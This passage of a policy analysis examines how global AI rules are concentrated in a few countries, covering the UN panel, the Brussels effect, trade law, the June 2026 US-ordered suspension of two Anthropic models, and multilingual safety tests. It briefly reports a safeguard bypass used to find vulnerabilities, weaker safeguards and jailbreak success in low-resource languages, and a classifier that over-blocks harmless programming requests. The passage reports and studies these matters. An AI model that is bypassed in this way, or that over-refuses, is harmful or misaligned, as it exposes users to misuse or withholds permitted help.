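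The panel has 40 members, who serve as individual experts, not government representatives. No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation, so the United States and China cannot dominate it by numbers. The Secretary-General nominates the members with regard to regional and gender balance, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The General Assembly approved the first 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

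The panel's seats are distributed much more evenly than those in SC 42 or the safety institute network. But the panel summarises research and may not prescribe policy. Most research on frontier models comes from a few countries and companies, so experts from poorer countries will help interpret evidence produced largely by others. They can still influence which risks the panel studies and which gaps it points out. The American vote against the panel is another obstacle, because many of the developers whose models the panel needs to understand are based in the United States.

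The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The General Assembly set its first session for July 2026 in Geneva and its second for 2027 in New York. Every UN member can speak, including the 118 countries that belong to none of the seven initiatives. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, and its co-chairs summarise the discussion. It therefore gives many more countries a say but does not guarantee them influence. Four months after the Geneva session, Guterres appealed in Barbados for a common framework within a year, which shows how much the Dialogue had left to negotiate.

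All countries have an equal vote in the General Assembly, but not all of them set its agenda. Two of its main AI resolutions date from 2024. The United States led the first and China the second. According to the World Internet Conference, the first is about safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and the second is about international cooperation on building AI capacity. Many developing countries co-sponsored them, and the resolution on capacity in particular reflected a demand they had made for years, though it took a major power to turn that demand into a text.

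### New Delhi and China's proposed organisation

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England, and the first in a developing country. India made development and access to AI the main themes, whereas the first summit had concentrated on the dangers of frontier models. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration, compared with 28 countries and the EU for the Bletchley Declaration. The UN had counted 118 countries that took part in none of the AI governance initiatives it sampled. That number would probably be much lower if the sample included the New Delhi declaration.

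Hosting the summit gave India influence over its subject. The trade-off was that the declaration is voluntary and general enough for governments with opposing views on regulation to accept.

A smaller agreement on the sidelines may have more practical effect. Combs (2026) reports in *India joins Pax Silica as Trump insists 'nothing changes' in trade deal* that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for AI and other technology. The other members Combs lists are Australia, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. India is the only one of the listed members that is not a high-income country, as Kenya is in the testing network. The US State Department announced that India and the United States had also agreed on a lighter approach to regulating AI, and criticised regions that were "stifling AI through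 overregulation".

India brings engineers, mineral processing and a huge market to this group, and the United States wanted it to join. Most poor countries have less to offer, so they have a harder time getting into small groups by persuasion alone. They depend more on bodies that admit every country.

In July 2025 China offered developing countries another option by proposing a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. China presents the plan as a way to give them a larger role and better access to the technology. An organisation with a permanent staff could train officials or prepare standards between meetings, which a yearly summit cannot do.

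Members' influence would depend largely on its rules. If China paid most of the budget, employed the secretariat and supplied the experts, members could end up like Uganda and Rwanda in SC 42, with a vote on texts that others have drafted. Publishing drafts, paying for travel and sharing the editors' posts fairly would do more to prevent that than signing up many members.

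## How rules made in a few places reach other countries

Foreign AI rules can affect countries that had no part in writing them. They spread through companies and lawmakers who follow the EU, through trade law, through governments that restrict what their own developers may offer abroad, and through outside help with national policy. Some of these channels create obligations for local firms or officials, and some protect people by making harm less likely or giving them a remedy for it. A country can receive obligations without protection, or protection without obligations.

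### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for other countries without negotiating with them. Bradford gives five conditions for it:

- The EU market is too large for companies to give up.
- The EU has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
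- The rules cover something that cannot easily move abroad to escape them, such as consumers.
- Companies find it cheaper or simpler to follow one standard everywhere than to run a separate version for Europe.

Bradford distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies choose to apply EU rules worldwide, from a de jure effect, in which other governments pass similar laws. For example, a company might add human review to its hiring software for the EU and keep it in the version it sells in Nigeria. Nigerian applicants would gain some protection, but the company could remove the feature whenever it liked. If Nigeria copied the EU rule, applicants would have a right to human review, although that right would do little for them without a regulator to enforce it.

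The AI Act also applies directly to providers and deployers outside the EU whose systems affect people in the EU, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains. A Kenyan firm that sells high-risk hiring software to a German employer will have to meet the Act's requirements, but Kenyan applicants will benefit only if the firm uses the same version at home. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) warns that countries like Guatemala may have to invest heavily in staff, technology and new rules to comply with EU requirements, which could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Most of that cost is still to come because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

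The best-known example of the Brussels effect is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, the GDPR's fines were large enough to worry company boards, and most multinationals found it easier to use similar standards everywhere than to manage different rules in each country. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that this does not prove the world endorses European values, since companies may comply only to avoid losing the EU market.

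### Do AI companies apply EU rules worldwide?

The evidence on AI is thin so far, and researchers disagree about Bradford's last condition. Schwab and colleagues describe both sides. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild how they stored and processed data, and after that they had little reason to keep a weaker system for other markets. With AI, a company can easily sell the same model everywhere and supply the risk assessments and disclosures only to European customers, because the extra paperwork costs little compared with building the model.

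The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so a developer that signed the code would find it expensive to make a less safe version for each other market. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different duties. A company can explain its decisions to rejected job applicants only in Europe, but it is harder to limit to Europe the training that makes a model refuse to help with a biological weapon. People in poorer countries are therefore more likely to benefit from the EU's rules on frontier models than from its rules on hiring or credit.

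*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined AI providers' privacy policies. The providers still use the GDPR's terms, but only Mistral, a French company, refers explicitly to the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. This is only weak evidence against a Brussels effect for AI. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only about three months when the study came out, and companies would mostly show their compliance in technical documents and safety frameworks, not in privacy policies.

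### Countries that borrow from the AI Act

Few governments have copied the Act. Anda Bologa of CEPA, an American think tank, found that Peru had adopted similar rules and that only Brazil and Canada were drafting them. Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but mainly because it belongs to the European single market. Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand chose lighter approaches.

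Governments that borrow from the EU AI Act tend to adopt its language of risk and leave out its more demanding parts. The table includes one of Nigeria's bills, which Okolo and Raji compare with the Act.

| Country | What its rules share with the AI Act | What they lack | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Risk categories, bans on some uses | Compulsory impact assessments for companies, a supervisor that can punish breaches itself | In force since January 2026, with deadlines up to 2029 |
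| South Korea | Duties based on risk and transparency | Bans, compulsory outside audits, large fines | In force since January 2026 |
| Brazil | Excessive, high and lower risk levels | Some high-risk duties, weakened after industry objected | Passed by the Senate in late 2024, not law by July 2026 |
| Nigeria | Risk assessment and penalties | Risk levels, detailed technical requirements | Bill, not law by July 2026 |

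The difference in fines is especially large. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won (about €21,000), while the EU's can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, that is €70 million, more than 3,000 times the Korean maximum.

Similar wording doesn't prove that a government copied the EU, because risk assessment also appears in many other international texts. Experts classify even the clearest cases differently. Bologa treats Brazil as one of the countries closest to the EU's model, while Kamath and Teevan (2025) list it with India and Japan among countries developing their own approaches to digital regulation. They think the Brussels effect is changing rather than dead, and that the EU should work with other countries as partners.

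Bologa gives several reasons why governments hesitate. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law that even European lawyers find hard to follow. The EU also legislated before international talks on AI had produced much agreement. Companies must pay for assessments and documentation before they can sell a high-risk product. Critics cited by Okolo and Raji say that an EU-style law may suit poorer countries badly because their social norms, economies and ability to enforce rules are different.

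In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new starting date for many of these systems as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, the duties start in August 2028. The postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*.

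The EU's delay has put Peru ahead of the law it borrowed from. Peru's first deadlines passed in September 2026, more than a year before the EU's main high-risk duties begin, so Peruvian officials cannot learn from European enforcement. There is no good evidence yet that another government weakened or dropped its rules because of the delay. The delay also cannot explain why so few countries had copied the Act by 2025, since Kamath and Teevan report that resistance to EU rules was apparent long before the EU set out to simplify them. Brazil may be a better test of the delay's influence, because its bill was still before the lower house when the EU changed its dates.

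The Act has strengthened binding protection most clearly within the EU, where it accounts for about two thirds of the gains in enforceability that Adams and colleagues counted worldwide.

### How trade law gives voluntary standards more force

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade aims to stop governments from using product rules to shut out imports. Under this agreement, a voluntary standard can become the starting point for national law.

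1. A government decides to set compulsory technical requirements for a product.
2. If a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, the government must base its rule on it. It may depart from the standard if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health.
3. A rule that follows the standard and has a legitimate aim benefits from a presumption that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.
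4. If a rule departs from the standard and could significantly affect trade, the government must notify other WTO members and consider their comments. Another member can also bring a formal complaint.

Suppose Ghana wants companies to test AI-based medical scanners on Ghanaian patients before selling them there, but an international standard requires tests without requiring local ones. Ghana would have to base its rule on the standard. It could add local tests if it showed why the standard alone would not protect its patients, but it would need lawyers and technical evidence to defend the rule. A ministry without either might adopt the standard unchanged.

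A poorer country can also use the agreement against a richer one. The EU once allowed only one species of fish, common in European waters, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru, which exports a different species, complained that an international food standard allowed a broader use of the name, and won in 2002. The WTO's appeal judges held that the complaining country must show that the standard would be effective and appropriate, which gives some protection to governments that depart from international standards. Under the agreement, developing countries should also not be expected to use standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs.

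It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. The agreement covers goods, such as cars and medical devices that contain AI, but not services, and an online chatbot is probably a service. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI, not what features a product must have, so it may not count as a relevant standard for a product rule. European standards do not qualify as international ones, because the committees that write them are not open to every WTO member. Enforcement is also weak, because the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 and a government that loses a dispute can now block the ruling by appealing.

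Trade law therefore places obligations on governments, but it protects people only if the standard does. It can help a country with few specialists by giving it a ready-made text, but it also makes stricter rules harder to defend. As a result, the few countries that supply most of a standard's editors have influence well beyond the companies that choose to follow it.

### The withdrawal of two American models in June 2026

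Governments where AI developers are based can also decide which AI models people in other countries may use. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners for defending computer systems.

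The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order.

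| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order calls for voluntary government review of advanced models and rules out compulsory licensing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
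| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

Ordinary users abroad lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, as Americans did, but for most people the practical loss was small. They could still use Anthropic's other models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

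Foreign organisations that used Mythos 5 fared worse. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary's letter of late June allowed the model's release to "certain trusted partners". The first partners to regain access were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the others, including those abroad. Catenaa lists 14 countries outside the United States with partners in the wider Mythos programme, and all but India are high-income. Most poor countries had no access in the first place, although they may benefit when partners repair software used worldwide.

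The equal treatment of ordinary users was partly an accident. The order targeted only foreigners, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic had no quick way to tell the two groups apart. If developers start verifying nationality, a similar order could cut off only foreigners.

The episode also changed how the model behaves for users around the world. While working with the government to have the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Both effects reached users in cities such as Nairobi and Lima, though their governments had no say in the change.

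In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, took the withdrawal as a warning that a foreign "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical, and called for Europe to build its own computing power and frontier models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) similarly described it as a warning to other countries not to build their future on American AI. France may have the money to act on that advice, but most poorer countries can only choose between foreign suppliers.

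### After the withdrawal

The US government also influenced the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI limited the model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and in early July the government agreed to a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing, even though the framework is officially voluntary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a similar shift, in which access to frontier models becomes a matter of national security instead of open politics.

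By October 2026 the government had still not released its framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders do not know whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The British AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the framework bars such sharing, even a close American ally with a well-funded institute could no longer examine American models before release.

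The Atlantic Council recommends public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of harm, and emergency orders that expire after 30 days unless the government renews them. These changes would help users everywhere by making sudden withdrawals of models less likely. American companies and Congress would gain more influence over such decisions, but foreign governments would not.

An earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers and restricted exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that developers could not export the weights of the most powerful closed models to countries such as China and Russia. In most other countries, only companies with headquarters in the top tier could store these weights, and only in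 data centres that met strict security rules. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025. Partly because of that, an essay in the Harvard Law Review finds the legal basis for the June 2026 order strained.

### China's export controls and open models

China also restricts exports of some AI technologies, and in 2020 it added several to its catalogue of restricted exports, including the kind that recommends content to individual users. If it extended such controls to its most capable models, the effect abroad would depend on what they covered. Under controls that covered running a model overseas but not using it online, a student in Ethiopia could keep using a Chinese chatbot, but a bank there that wanted to run the model on its own computers might have to wait for a Chinese licence. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, cut off an online service.

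The 2025 American rule exempted models whose weights anyone can download. Such models are a poorer country's best protection against losing access, because a government that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever the American or Chinese government decides. But this protection depends on developers continuing to publish their best models, and a country still needs computers and engineers to run them.

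Open models also weaken the safety argument for controlling AI at the source. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They can improve later versions, but they cannot recall a copy that turns out to be dangerous or force its users to install new safeguards. Whoever runs the copy has to provide the safeguards, which is hardest in countries with few specialists.

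### Policies written with outside help

Outside advice can shape a country's priorities before the country has AI rules. Donors, UN agencies, consultancies and technology companies may pay for research, run workshops or help draft a strategy. In a foreword to Adams and colleagues' report, Robert Opp describes the UN Development Programme's AI work in more than 50 countries, which includes assessments of local conditions, help with strategies, and training.

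Rwanda's ICT ministry and utilities regulator prepared the country's *National AI Policy* with support from the German development agency GIZ, The Future Society and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali, and the cabinet approved it in 2023. The policy covers skills, computing power, data, the use of AI in government and business, and ethical guidelines.

Rwanda had already made digital technology central to its development plans, and its government decided what to adopt, so outside support does not show that foreigners chose these priorities. The country also has an unusually effective administration for its income, so its good scores on AI policy do not show what the advisers contributed. Comparing early drafts with the final text would give better evidence of the advisers' influence.

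Such a strategy creates few obligations and protects people only if the government acts on it. Advisers may also have their own interests. For example, a company that sells AI to governments has reason to recommend adopting AI before regulating it.

Funders also influence policy through what they choose to support. Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation himself, criticises the field for preferring literacy campaigns and conferences, which are easy to fund and measure and cause little controversy. He says it has been slower to pay for independent oversight, audits and help for people who are harmed. This matches the results of the Responsible AI index, in which work on AI literacy is far more common than independent oversight. It may also reflect how aid works, since a single grant can pay for a strategy, but a regulator needs salaries every year.

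## Is the concentration of standard-setting a problem?

Some researchers think it is unfair and harmful for a few countries to write AI rules that affect everyone else. Others accept this for frontier AI because they think a small group of governments can control the most serious risks soonest. Each argument has four premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### The case against concentration

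Okolo and Raji give one of the fullest versions of this argument. In outline, it runs:

1. A few states and companies write the rules for AI.
2. Those rules reflect their writers' priorities.
3. Other countries have to accept the rules because they depend on the technology.
4. The rules then fail people in those countries.

Few people dispute that a small group writes most of the rules. Okolo and Raji include companies in that group, because firms such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards in practice through products that everyone else uses. Company leaders also have direct access to heads of government. In June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to a working lunch with G7 leaders, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

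Poorer countries do have some seats at these meetings. France involved Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya in the G7 discussions. In July, Rwanda's president helped launch an ITU commission whose roughly 44 members include the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, alongside executives from Nvidia and Amazon. But these are political forums, and rich countries still hold most of the posts responsible for drafting technical standards and testing methods.

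There is also some evidence that rules reflect their writers' priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions made before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A text by researchers and campaigners would therefore probably differ from one by governments. However, Tanner and colleagues do not separate rich governments from poor ones.

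The team behind a safety test similarly decides which harms and settings to include, as *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out. Databases of AI incidents could reveal what the tests missed, but they draw mostly on English-language news and are less likely to include harm to people in remote or marginalised communities.

One objection is that foreign rules may not be displacing any local safety agenda, since African governments say little about frontier risks. If those governments had more influence over global rules, the rules might contain less about safety overall and would probably cover different dangers. Iluobe and Selvan note that Kenya's strategy treats "data colonialism", lost jobs and the power of platforms as problems for AI governance.

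The claim that poorer countries must accept foreign rules rests on their dependence on foreign technology. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, says developing countries mostly rely on the United States or China for frontier AI. Many therefore put access to the technology ahead of independent regulation. Danish (2026), who works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing-country governments, warns in *AI and the Global South* that these countries could become permanent suppliers of data and cheap labour to an industry whose profits go elsewhere. Danish cites ITU figures showing that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries.

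However, a government can depend on a technology and still regulate its use, even without a domestic AI industry. Mexican law requires digital platforms to explain how their algorithms assign work, including how customer ratings affect it. Danish recommends that developing countries combine broad rules on AI with stricter ones for high-impact industries, and revise both as they learn what works.

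Countries that depend on foreign AI models have to accept the safety training and filters that developers build into them, but they keep considerable freedom to regulate how people use those models. Ghana, for example, could require a person to review every automated decision on social benefits, but it could not change which requests an American model refuses.

### Safety in other languages and places

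If imported safety measures fail people in poorer countries, the failures should show up in tests of models in those countries' languages. Recent tests do find failures, but their size varies greatly with the language, the model and the kind of harm.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the results of the safety institutes' joint test of models in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. People who knew each language then judged whether the responses were acceptable.

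On average, 85% of one model's responses were acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but always within about 10–15%. Protection against attempts to bypass safeguards was weakest. On privacy, however, results in English were worse than in the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

The two models' Swahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points. For a Swahili speaker, the choice of model could therefore matter more than the choice between Swahili and English. These results are tentative, because the institutes mostly ran each test once, had few reviewers per language and used models that are now old.

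A newer test produced worse results. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and isiZulu. Each set of prompts was based on a scenario in a particular country, such as a local ethnic conflict or a shortage of health care, and had equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests. Three native speakers labelled every prompt as safe or unsafe.

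The researchers first tested guardrail models, AI systems that screen requests for harm. They used the F1 score, which falls both when a model misses harmful requests and when it flags harmless ones. Nearly half of the models scored 53% or less. Because half of the requests were harmless, random guessing would score about 50%.

General chatbots were better at recognising harmful requests than these specialised filters. But when Azime and colleagues checked whether models refused harmful requests and helped with the rest, the scores were below 60%. Many apparent refusals were language failures, in which a model wrote text too poor to be useful. Such a model would also fail a nurse or farmer with an ordinary question, yet an evaluator who simply counted unhelpful answers to harmful requests would conclude that it was safe.

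*AfriGuard* has a weakness too, because an American model, Grok 3, wrote its scenarios and prompts in English. Software translated them, and native speakers then corrected them. Local reviewers could reject an implausible scenario but could not add a danger missing from Grok 3's scenarios.

Some of the gap is closing. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that recent models give far fewer harmful answers than older ones to plain requests in low-resource languages. Most of that progress concerns harms that people recognise everywhere, such as violent crime. Developers may find it harder to prevent harms that take local knowledge to recognise.

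In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that tests written in English miss many of these local harms even when translated. In one case they cite, an open-weight OpenAI model told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. A translated test would cover those products only if someone who knew them had added a question about them.

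Community testing can find such gaps. For *Going PLACES* (2026), researchers trained residents of smaller cities in India, Ghana and Nigeria to test image generators. The residents found images that violated religious norms, ignored local customs or carried ominous symbolism, problems that existing safety frameworks did not cover. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) reports that models also struggle with culturally specific risks in Southeast Asia.

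Rich countries have this problem too. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) gives the example of Singapore, where possessing e-cigarettes is illegal, so a model that follows Western assumptions may encourage a crime. In the joint test by safety institutes, Canadian evaluators translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt, about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, no longer tested anything because the poem's Canadian copyright expired in 2016.

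More attention to local norms will not always make a model safer. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested whether 21 models can distinguish norms that apply everywhere from those of a particular culture. All but one model, which had unusual refusals, gave harmful responses at least 29% of the time. The models did worst when a statement presented a universal norm as merely local. A developer who taught a model to defer to local custom could therefore make it easier for someone to excuse violence as tradition.

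### Does concentration cause these failures?

The tests show that models protect some people less well, but they do not show that the concentration of rule-making is the cause. The shortage of training text in Wolof or Oromo would remain a problem even if Senegal and Ethiopia wrote every AI standard. The safety institutes also found weaker safeguards in Japanese and Mandarin, although Japan and China have considerable influence over standards.

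Governments outside the main centres could also demand more of AI developers than they do. Only 47 of the 135 countries in the Responsible AI index have a framework on cultural and linguistic diversity. Adams and colleagues found that few of these frameworks require developers to use diverse data or adapt their systems to local conditions. Governments more often pay for language technology themselves, as Singapore does with models for Southeast Asian languages.

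Critics of concentration can reply that standards influence what developers measure. If a widely used standard required safety tests in every language in which a company sells its model, more companies would look for failures in Hausa. This is plausible, but none of these studies compares standards that poorer countries helped to write with standards written without them.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* states that its argument would fail if an automated tester with an English-based list of harms found local dangers as often as evaluators from the country did, because local participation would then add little to testing. The argument would also fail if the harms that English tests miss were spread randomly across languages and countries, or if incident databases absorbed reports in other languages as quickly as English ones. The African results make a random spread unlikely,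 but the comparison between automated and local testers would bear most directly on who should write the tests.

### The case for a small group

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a prominent case for rule-making by a limited coalition in June 2026. With the premises spelled out, the argument is:

1. The gravest AI risks arise where developers train the most capable models.
2. Only a few states can bind those developers.
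3. Safety achieved there benefits everyone.
4. Smaller groups agree on rules faster.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants independent testers to examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Democracies would coordinate these rules, share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join this coalition later if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would.

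Amodei has a commercial interest in part of this plan, because limits on chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But the plan would also let a government block Anthropic's own models.

Other writers would form the small group differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with national regulation and adds an international agency, an agreement on secure chips and an American-led partnership of allies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that the United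 States focus on domestic rules that other countries could adopt later.

### Where risks arise and who can control them

AI training is highly concentrated. The UN's scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. These two governments could therefore inspect or restrict most large training runs. This makes the premise that the gravest risks arise in a few places strong for dangers that depend on a model's abilities.

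The case for concentrated standard-setting is weaker for open-weight models, because their risks can change after release. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which adapting a model to a new language weakened its safeguards, even though the training data were harmless. A team in Nairobi or Jakarta could therefore make a model less safe by adapting it to the local language. The team would need to run its own safety tests, even if the original developer had tested the model carefully.

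The argument for letting a small group set standards does not apply to harms that depend mainly on how organisations use AI. In his foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Robert Opp explains that countries adopt AI through many small choices about procurement, office software and online platforms. At best, the argument justifies a small group setting standards for frontier risks, with the rest of AI policy left to wider negotiations or national law.

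The EU also has power over developers based elsewhere, because it can bind companies that want to sell there. A large enough group of poorer countries might gain similar power as buyers, although its members would have less money to spend.

Home governments may also choose not to use their power, or use it for other purposes. In June 2026, the United States cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models. That same month, according to Tanner and colleagues, a presidential memorandum ordered national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Such limits can include safety rules, so a home government may weaken some protections while strengthening others.

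Amodei partly acknowledges this problem. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI, and he wants checks on both, including protection against political favouritism in decisions to block a model. These checks would be mostly domestic, so Kenyans, for example, could not vote out an American official who made a bad decision.

### Does safety at the frontier reach everyone?

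A model that refuses to help design a pathogen protects people far beyond the country that tested it. Poorer countries might gain the most. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) notes that many of them have weak defences against cyberattacks and hospitals with little spare capacity.

The protection has gaps, however. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, warns that safety training can weaken outside English. The warning covers even the gravest risks, such as chemical and biological weapons. Since the effects of such weapons could cross borders, a gap in one language could endanger people in other countries. This gives rich countries a selfish reason to include speakers of many languages in their tests.

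A coalition also cannot guarantee the safety of models developed outside it. Leicht says in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no country can alone solve the problem of misuse of open models somewhat behind the frontier. If a developer outside the coalition published a dangerous model, the coalition's tests would not protect anyone from it.

The wider benefits of AI would depend on membership in the coalition. Amodei wants to make joining attractive and staying out disadvantageous, partly by reserving advanced chips for members. A non-member would still gain from a lower risk of engineered pandemics but might lose access to the technology. The claim that "everyone benefits" is therefore fair when applied to preventing a catastrophe, but not to the coalition as a whole.

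### Are small groups faster?

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that groups with restricted membership have driven most international work on AI, while the UN system has produced few concrete commitments. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that the New Delhi summit would be too crowded and have too many agendas to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. The summit's declaration was voluntary and general, which fits that prediction.

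But small groups often stall too, so size alone does not determine speed. Leicht describes even the G7 as paralysed by tensions between the United States, Russia and Europe. In May 2026 the G7 updated its reporting framework for AI developers, yet the leaders' texts a month later did not mention it. The network of ten safety institutes took 20 months from its first meeting to publish full guidance on testing. The UN's panel of 40 experts, whose task was different, presented a preliminary report about five months after the General Assembly approved its members.

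Ryan argues that an agreement on frontier AI needs broad membership to work, because inspectors have to see the places where risks arise, including in rival countries, and because governments are more likely to obey rules they helped write. He cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, which included rivals as well as allies.

Ryan also raises a serious difficulty for his own position. Countries spent about a decade negotiating inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that governments should start early on designing ways to verify an AI agreement. But the same history also supports the case on Amodei's side for beginning with a few willing countries, because one powerful state can stop a broad agreement after years of work.

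### Three centres of power

Power over AI is split between Washington, Brussels and Beijing, but both arguments assume that one group writes the rules. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to examine whether AI governance could remain fragmented. The question has since become more pressing. Pax Silica, the American-led group on technology supply chains, grew to 24 signatories in June 2026, including the EU, El Salvador and Kazakhstan. A month later, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

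A poorer country that can choose between American and Chinese suppliers may get better terms than one with a single supplier. But it still writes none of the rules, and a small ministry may have to understand several sets of requirements. Fragmentation therefore changes the objection to concentrated standard-setting but does not remove it.

The case for a small group is weaker because a coalition of democracies would not cover Chinese models, including open-weight ones that people in many poorer countries can download. Amodei wants to keep the democracies ahead by restricting chip exports, while Scher and colleagues want to include China in the agreement. The World Internet Conference's 2025 study argues that export controls leave less room for cooperation, and proposes a system centred on the UN. Chinese companies affected by such controls contributed to that study.

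The split may be narrower for the worst risks. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that compatible measures are emerging in Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi. They include a shared list of extreme risks, thresholds based on computing power, tests before release and incident reporting. These measures could work together without a treaty, much as aviation safety began with narrow, practical steps. But some are voluntary, and China's binding rules on generative AI set no computing threshold.

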